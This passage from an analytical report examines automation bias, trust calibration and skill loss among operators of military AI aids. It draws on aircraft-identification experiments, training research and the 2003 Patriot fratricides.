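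Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In an experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) found that people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid did not flag.

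Operators stop checking unmarked vehicles partly because they so rarely find anything. Suppose 10,000 vehicles include 100 launchers, and a recogniser marks 95 per cent of the launchers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of everything else. Only 5 of the 9,410 unmarked vehicles are launchers, so an operator would have to inspect about 1,900 of them, on average, to find one. If the recogniser misses 40 per cent of launchers in forest, the figure there falls to about 240, which is still a long and dull search. Inspecting every unmarked vehicle is rarely practical, so a unit might inspect a random sample, or have one person search the video without seeing the machine's marks.

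The same recogniser produces 590 alarms, of which 495 are false. About five in six alarms are therefore wrong, even though the recogniser correctly classifies 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the real event is. An operator who learns to ignore these alarms will ignore the 95 real ones too. The developers of Auto GCAS delayed its pull-ups because of a similar worry.

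Disuse also appears in military simulations. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that low trust in autonomous agents hindered collaboration in simulated work with remotely piloted aircraft.

### Experiments on a military task

In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) asked about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aeroplane hidden. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers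 chose at random whether the advice was correct.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The chance of a participant switching answers after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, and about 1.7 points more common when the algorithm was described as "extensively tested".

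These figures measure reliance, not misuse, because a switch to a correct answer counts the same as a switch to a wrong one. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser, and much of the switching may have been sensible.

Kahn and colleagues then ran the experiment on future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed it. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aeroplane to work out the answer.

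| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, although the two groups' average trust scores were almost the same. A survey of trust alone would not have shown this difference. However, the cadets on balance disagreed with the narrower claim that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

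The cadets also paid attention to testing, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets' habit is reasonable because tested equipment usually works better, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a label, so a misleading label might affect them more than it would affect civilians.

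The last row of the table probably overstates disuse. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but their counts seem to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have involved AI advice of any kind, and the table in the study covers 516. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rate of disuse is probably much lower than 44 per cent.

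The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. They were also much better at recognising the aeroplanes, so they needed advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it.

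Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The cadets still followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations, which is compatible with that conclusion. Education may reduce the bias without removing it. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer when no advice came. It also took a median of 12 minutes, too short to imitate the months of correct output that might make a real operator complacent.

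Other evidence suggests that experiments on the public exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the others paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to check the system's output. Military analysts care more about the answer, but in wartime they may also be tired and short of time, so the results from experts may not apply to them.

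### Remedies

Many designers propose to show operators how confident the machine is in each output. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its confidence as it changed. Those who saw it had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

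Displaying the recogniser's confidence would address the problem in the forest example, because it replaces an average with a figure for the case at hand. It works only if the figure is right, and recognisers can show high confidence when they are wrong about unfamiliar objects. If the recogniser shows 95 per cent in forest, where it is right 60 per cent of the time, even careful operators will skip checks they would otherwise have made. Testers would have to compare the displayed confidence with the actual error rate in each kind of terrain.

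Explanations have worked less well. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI aid for judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the aid's answer, whether or not it was correct, and helped them no more than a simple confidence figure. For example, a recogniser might highlight a long, straight shape on a lorry to explain the label "launcher", and the highlight would look convincing even if the shape were a tree trunk. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

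An explanation is more useful when it helps the operator check the output. If the recogniser highlighted the part of the video it had used, the analyst could zoom in and see bark. According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently.

Making people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer is a direct way to reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this measure and two similar ones, which made people wait for the answer or ask for it. In their experiment, 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, and the measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. They did not eliminate it, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A programme that chose its interface by operator preference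 might therefore reject the design that best limits reliance on wrong advice.

Both aeroplane experiments already included this remedy, because participants had to answer before they saw any advice. An analyst who sees the label "launcher" as soon as the video opens has no such protection, and may follow wrong labels more often than the cadets did. But answering first takes time, so it would be far more suitable for an analyst assessing a ship's cargo than for a crew with 30 seconds to stop a rocket. It also helps only when people have enough information to form their own view.

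A different approach is to tell users in advance how much evidence there is about a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates a system for a particular task on five dimensions: how well its performance is known, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. On each dimension, the system gets a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive), and it must meet every requirement of a level to earn it.

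Under the scheme, ChatGPT running GPT-4, assessed as an aid for a nuclear non-proliferation analyst with questions about nuclear science, gets level 3 for usability and level 2 for performance, bias and robustness, and safety and security. Public tests had measured its general knowledge of science but not its performance on this task. It gets level 1 for transparency because users cannot inspect the model's weights. A specialised model that detects earthquake waves in Italian data shows almost the opposite pattern, with level 3 for performance but level 1 for usability. A user who judged the two models by ease of use would therefore put more trust in the one with the lower performance rating.

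For the recogniser, the most valuable requirement is at level 3 for bias and robustness, where developers must tell users the conditions in which they should and should not use the system. A developer who published only the 95 per cent figure could not reach that level. The levels measure how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is, so a thoroughly tested recogniser that is usually wrong could score highly. Users might easily misread a rating of 4 as a recommendation. Steinmetz and colleagues report no experiment on whether people who see the ratings rely on systems more appropriately.

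### Raising trust or calibrating it

Military officials often speak of trust as something to increase. In May 2024 the CDAO introduced its test frameworks as "aimed at building trust in AI-enabled systems". There is a serious case for this. Unused equipment protects nobody, and a crew that ignores an accurate missile warning may die. Operators new to a system have not seen it succeed, and one early false alarm may permanently discourage them from using it. In the table of checking policies, when the harm is 100 units, an operator who checks every label incurs twice the loss of one who never checks. Even crude persuasion to trust the recogniser more would improve that operator's results.

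People who readily trust automation are sometimes better at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of readiness to trust automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though Lee and See say this explanation needs more research.

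The case for calibration starts with the other column of the same table, where a wrong label does 1,000 units of harm and the operator who never checks incurs five times the loss of one who always does. A campaign to build trust would reduce checks at both levels of harm, in forest as well as in open country. Calibration could raise trust in one place and lower it in another. At a harm of 100 units, the operator who checks only in forest does better than one who always checks or one who never does.

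Raising operators' trust in a system also helps calibrate it when the system performs consistently well and operators underrate it. The two aims conflict when performance varies or trust is already high enough. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has recognised this. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* reports that the office wanted tests to show whether users' trust is justified by the evidence, or so high that it impedes meaningful human judgement and control.

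Calibrating trust, unlike building it, requires knowing how the system performs in each condition. For a learned model, that means testing it in forest, snow and any other conditions the unit may meet. Pomales and Charnetzki propose checklists that cover whether developers have defined how the system should behave outside the model's safe operating bounds. This is useful to establish early, but it does not provide an error rate. Where nobody has tested the system, the error rate *p* is unknown, and an operator has no sound basis for assuming that it is the 5 per cent on the label.

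## Training, mental models and the loss of skill

Operators learn where a system fails either from training or from using it. When failures are rare, they learn little about them from use, and using the system can also erode the skills they would need if it stopped working. Training therefore has to teach operators where the system fails and maintain those skills.

### What training has to supply

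Training has to give operators a mental model of the system, meaning an understanding good enough to predict what it will do. It also has to give them boundary awareness, which is knowledge of the conditions in which the system works well, works badly or is untested. Finally, operators need enough practice at intervening to do it under pressure.

The CDAO's test guidance describes a simple error in an operator's mental model. The classifier always returns its best guess, but the operator thinks it can answer "I don't know". Suppose it labels 1,000 objects, of which 950 are familiar and 50 are of kinds for which it has no label. It gets 98 per cent of the familiar ones right, which leaves 19 errors. The operator expects the other 50 to come back as "I don't know", and so expects 19 wrong labels among 950, or 2 per cent. But those 50 all get wrong labels too, so the true error rate is 69 in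 1,000, or 6.9 per cent. An instructor could correct this belief in one sentence, without explaining neural networks, and developers could make it true by giving the classifier an "unknown" output.

An analyst may know that the classifier always outputs a guess but not know that nobody has tested it in snow. Instructors can easily leave untested conditions out of a course because they have no examples of failure to show.

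Operators also need practice. An instructor can teach "reject the label if the scene looks wrong" in a minute, but an operator who has never done so with a commander waiting on the radio may hesitate for too long.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can leave operators least prepared for the cases that matter most. The paper concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its main argument runs:

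1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be the routine ones.
2. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.
3. Something unusual is then happening, so the operator needs more skill than in normal work.
4. People keep a skill only by using it and seeing the results.
5. The machine now does the work that gave them this practice.
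6. Operators are therefore likely to be out of practice when they most need their skill.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that unused skills fade. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge expects an experienced operator who has only watched the machine for years to perform like a beginner again, and to struggle to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy corrections.

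Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Machine-learning aids mostly take over recognition and judgement, which are the skills that would fade faster if the result also holds for military analysts.

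Operators who take over suddenly also lack a feel for the current situation. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An analyst who has watched a street for half an hour has a similar advantage over one who first sees it when a label appears.

Watching the machine full time does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

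The argument is weaker where stopping is safe. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge advises designers to make it automatic, and nobody then needs the skill to take over. A turret guarding a quiet base could hold fire whenever its recogniser failed, but an air-defence battery under attack could not safely do the same.

In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Imagery analysis may lose skills in the same way if the analysts who learned to read pictures before classifiers arrived retire and their successors have never worked without one.

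Endsley (2023), a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. A review of 37 studies also found very little correlation between how aware people were of a situation and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Operators who don't notice their skills fading are unlikely to ask for practice.

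### Measured loss of skill

To measure skill loss, researchers need to know how well the same people would have done if they had never used the machine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill by time *t*, in words, as

λ_t = quality of unaided decisions after repeated assistance − quality of unaided decisions had there been no assistance.

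A negative value means people have lost skill, and a positive value means they have gained it. Nobody can observe both quantities in the same person, so a good study compares similar groups with and without the aid. The paper calls the evidence for skill loss "nascent".

The most discussed figures come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and an AI aid can mark possible growths on the live video. The work somewhat resembles watching drone footage, though the doctor also steers the camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found a marked decline in what experienced doctors detected without the aid. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change at three Norwegian clinics.

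| | Poland, 2025 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Measure | Share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | Share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Before the aid | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Without the aid, later | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
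| When "later" was | While the centres were using the aid in other examinations | After the researchers had removed the aid |

The Polish study compared two three-month periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. It also notes that two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although they probably would have if the doctors had become less skilled.

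The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often after the aid was gone, five more often and two about as often as before. Neither study had a comparison group that never used the aid, so neither measures λ directly.

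Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, strong while doctors are used to having the aid and gone some time after they lose it. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant to defence, because an operator whose recogniser fails mid-mission has been relying on it until that moment and does not have months to readjust.

The aid raised the less experienced Norwegian doctors' rate from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had it. Once it was gone, they did no better than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients, so months of working with the aid had produced no measurable learning.

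Studies of other civilian work also suggest that AI can hinder learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They did not work significantly faster. In a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse after the help was withdrawn. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may reflect who needed help. The experiment with novice engineers is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because the novices had little skill to lose and were failing to build it.

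### Unknown boundaries, updates and rare failures

An instructor could look up how the automation in the plants Bainbridge described would behave, but even the developers of a machine-learning model often cannot say where it will fail. Endsley points out that operators then have to build their mental models from experience. These mental models are often wrong, and people resist correcting them.

A new version of a recogniser can suddenly make its operators' correct mental model false. Suppose a unit's recogniser handles 800 vehicles in daylight, 100 in snow and 100 at dusk. The crew has learned that it struggles in snow, so they check every snow label and no others, and their checks catch every error. After developers install a new version, the same checks may no longer do so.

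| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in daylight | 8 | 8 |
| Errors in snow | 40 | 5 |
| Errors at dusk | 1 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Errors that get through if the crew checks only snow | 9 | 28 |

The recogniser has improved, yet three times as many errors get past the crew. If the crew learns to check the recogniser's output at dusk instead of in snow, 13 errors get through. Checking in both conditions reduces this to 8 but requires twice as many checks.

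Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied this problem and proposed a measure of how well an update suits its existing users:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

In the example, the old version got 99 dusk labels right and the new one got 80, so compatibility at dusk is at most 81 per cent. A developer who reports only overall accuracy would still announce the new version as an improvement. Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary training methods on data from three high-stakes fields and found that these methods did not produce compatible updates.

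Rare failures make experience misleading in another way. If a system fails once in 500 uses on average, and each use is independent, the chance that a trainee sees no failure in 100 uses is

(499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a system fails once in 500 uses on average and each trainee uses it 100 times, about 41 trainees in a class of 50 would finish the course without seeing it fail. A trainee would need about 350 uses for an even chance of seeing a failure and about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance. The absence of failures is also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that failed five times as often would still get through 100 uses without one 37 per cent of the time.

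The failures of learned models tend to cluster under particular conditions, which makes it even harder for trainees to learn when a system will fail. If a system fails only in snow and 50 trainees take the course in summer, none of them will see it fail.

### Approaches to training

Instructors can plant failures in a simulator, such as ten wrong labels among 100, so that every trainee meets several. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this idea with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had met failures of the aid in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not fully prevent them from following wrong advice. According to Bainbridge, crude simulators are enough to teach a system's basic behaviour, but teaching fast reactions requires realistic ones.

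The main objection to planting failures in training is that instructors can plant only the ones they know about. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems, and thinks it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The Army's training of Patriot missile crews later drew similar criticism. Trainees who see a failure in one of every ten cases may also become less alert when they join a unit and see one in 500.

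A unit could keep operators alert by planting errors in their live work, but Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer deliberately made to fail more often. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener soon afterwards that the image was planted. An intelligence unit might do the same with old clips and labels known to be wrong, if it could be certain that nobody would act on a planted target.

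Retraining operators after each update deals directly with outdated mental models. Endsley recommends it, along with testing each new version with its users before release. Support for retraining comes more from evidence of the problem, such as Bansal and colleagues' results, than from trials of retraining itself. The main difficulty is carrying it out, because instructors cannot teach what has changed unless developers have tested both versions in each condition, and crews in combat may have no time for a course. If commanders delay the update until crews have trained, they leave known faults in service. Developers can reduce the need for retraining by penalising a new version for errors that the old one did not make, though this may make it somewhat less accurate overall.

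General education about AI stays useful for longer, because lessons such as "a classifier may be confidently wrong about unfamiliar objects" still apply after a system is updated. The aeroplane experiments give mixed evidence that such education helps. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though perhaps not because of their education. Members of the public who knew a little about AI relied on it most, so a short course might increase over-reliance. Operators also cannot learn from general education that a particular recogniser fails at dusk. The Pentagon wants staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the AI they use, but Wood (2026) notes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the Pentagon does not explain how they should acquire it.

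Wood proposes treating the operator as a handler, like a soldier who works with a combat dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind but knows the dog well enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood wants the handlers of an opaque military AI to start working with it while developers are still training it. They would study its data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. Later they would take it on operations, help technicians find out what went wrong, and have some say in how it was retrained. They would also be responsible for what it did, and would have to halt a strike they thought too dangerous.

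Much of this would be useful even without the comparison to dogs. Somebody who has spent weeks trying to fool a classifier will probably know its boundaries better than somebody who has read the manual. But Wood only sketches the idea, reports no trial of it, and concedes that familiarity does not lead directly to good predictions without some technical knowledge. Results for a similar idea are mixed. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which structured learning exercises helped people understand the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. In their own simulation of planning a strike, human and AI expertise rise together for the first 30 minutes. But they built the simulation on the assumption that people learn from the AI's feedback, so it is not evidence that real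 staff would.

The comparison with dogs fails in several ways, some of which Wood acknowledges. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of bad data or electronic attack, and a network can spread one fault to many vehicles at once. Handlers can usually see when a dog is frightened, but a classifier can be wrong without giving any sign they could learn to recognise. Updates can also change the system's behaviour more abruptly than a dog's character ever changes.

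Wood also worries that handlers will become attached to their robots. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot that was meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software, so that the vehicle remains expendable. That might work, although a handler who is fond of the software may be slow to report its faults.

### Where training cannot help

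Of the five conditions for stopping a mishap, training can improve noticing, understanding and skill in using the controls. It cannot give an operator a second sensor or more time before impact. Suppose a crew has independent information for 90 per cent of the machine's errors and enough time for 50 per cent. If the two conditions are unrelated and training makes everything else perfect, the crew will stop only 45 per cent of the errors (0.9 × 0.5).

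Bainbridge accepts that heavily practised responses can give operators some time in moderately fast failures. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and she says engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A defence ministry cannot always follow this advice, because an enemy can launch missiles whether or not the ministry has a safe way to intercept them. It can still avoid counting the operator as a safeguard against failures that fast.

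Failures of both training and design contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* reports that pilots lacked adequate training in switching the system off. Better training might have helped, but the crew of the second aircraft did cut power to the motor the system used, and then could not correct the aircraft's trim by hand. The system relied on a single sensor at a time, and a design that compared two sensors could have prevented both emergencies.

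Johnsen and Park cite a systematic study from 2022 that supports the civil hierarchy of controls. That hierarchy puts training near the bottom, as does the American military's order of preference. Programmes are still tempted to rely on training because they can add a course after the design is fixed and blame any later mishap on an operator who forgot it. Before paying for another course, a programme could compare its most experienced crews with its newest in the same simulated emergencies. If both miss about the same number of errors, the money would be better spent on the design.

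## Two accidents in which people and machines failed together

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army's training had taught the crews to trust the system. On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed a school at Minab in southern Iran. The military's record of the site was years out of date, and some staff had expected AI software to detect this. Investigators have published a good deal about the Patriot losses, but most public evidence about Minab comes from anonymous officials.

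### How Patriot decides what to shoot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew runs the engagement. The computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object's transponder answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

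John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 losses. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers and urged developers to be cautious, but he failed to persuade them.

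Patriot's classifier used rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning. The case is still relevant because Patriot's operators, like many operators of learned systems, had to accept or reject a machine's label in very little time. Kahn and colleagues used Patriot as a case study in their 2024 paper on automation bias and AI safety. A learned classifier would probably be harder to correct, because engineers could at least read Patriot's criteria for a missile and see that they were too broad.

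### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before three in the morning local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The air forces had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed it.

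As the pilot began to descend, the Tornado's path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen instantly.

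The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

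The board said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew could radio its neighbour in a minute and probably not in ten seconds. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's path was changing. If it had been a real missile, however, waiting could have killed the crew.

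US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence by the crew and that nobody was disciplined.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Pilots already feared the Patriot system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado was lost. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

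Commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected it and concluded that it was heading for that battery and the unit under its protection. The reports made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

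The agreement between the two Patriot batteries was weak evidence that the missile was real. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close to one another tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. If the second battery's radar helped create the false track, its report could not independently confirm the first.

Accounts differ on how the missiles came to be fired. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered two launches. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

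Patriot's newest interceptor had its own seeker, which it used as it neared the target. Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and that it locked on to White's aircraft because the aircraft happened to be there. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that the case did not warrant discipline.

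### Why Patriot's record looked better than it was

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,500 sorties. American batteries made eleven engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, against friendly aircraft. (*Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it counts the F-16 incident, in which the American pilot fired.) Both rates are accurate, but a crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the 18 per cent figure. The record was worse for targets identified as anti-radiation missiles, since the only one that American batteries engaged was the Tornado.

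The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack far better than a campaign with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control.

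In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traces the accidents further back, to two causes. The first is "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated every function they could and left the rest to operators without checking that people could do it. The second is that crews misused the automation. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but the training course never included this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts, and its own board criticised the training for drilling routines instead of judgement.

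*Machine Failing* mainly blames the way the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They did not test it with operators until the design was almost finished and too late to change. On this view, more experienced crews would not have helped much, because they would still have had very little time or information.

That seems right for the Tornado. An experienced operator in the same van would have seen the same symbol, had no better picture of the airspace and received no transponder reply either. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, if Hawley's account of the order is correct. A tactical director who remembered that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode could have avoided giving the order without extra time or information.

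The table sets out where people could have prevented the two losses, or contributed to them.

| Point | What people did | Design | Trust | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before the war | Found misclassifications but did not get them fixed | Missile criteria stayed broad | The Army was confident after 1991 | Crews did not learn of the problem |
| Tornado: IFF checks | Ground crew and navigator checked the IFF but missed the fault | Cockpit might not show a power failure | Airmen had no reason to doubt it | Instructions for flying without IFF were misleading |
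| Tornado: decision to fire | Crew fired instead of waiting | No wider air picture and no Mode 1 codes | Crew had learned to trust the label | Drills covered generic threats, not false alarms |
| F/A-18: confirming the track | Three posts reinforced one another's error | Nearby radars could create false tracks | Each report made the others more believable | Little practice in questioning a track |
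| F/A-18: launcher order | Director meant to prepare but triggered a launch (Hawley's account) | "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Units relied on standby for a second look | Director did not know or recall the effect |
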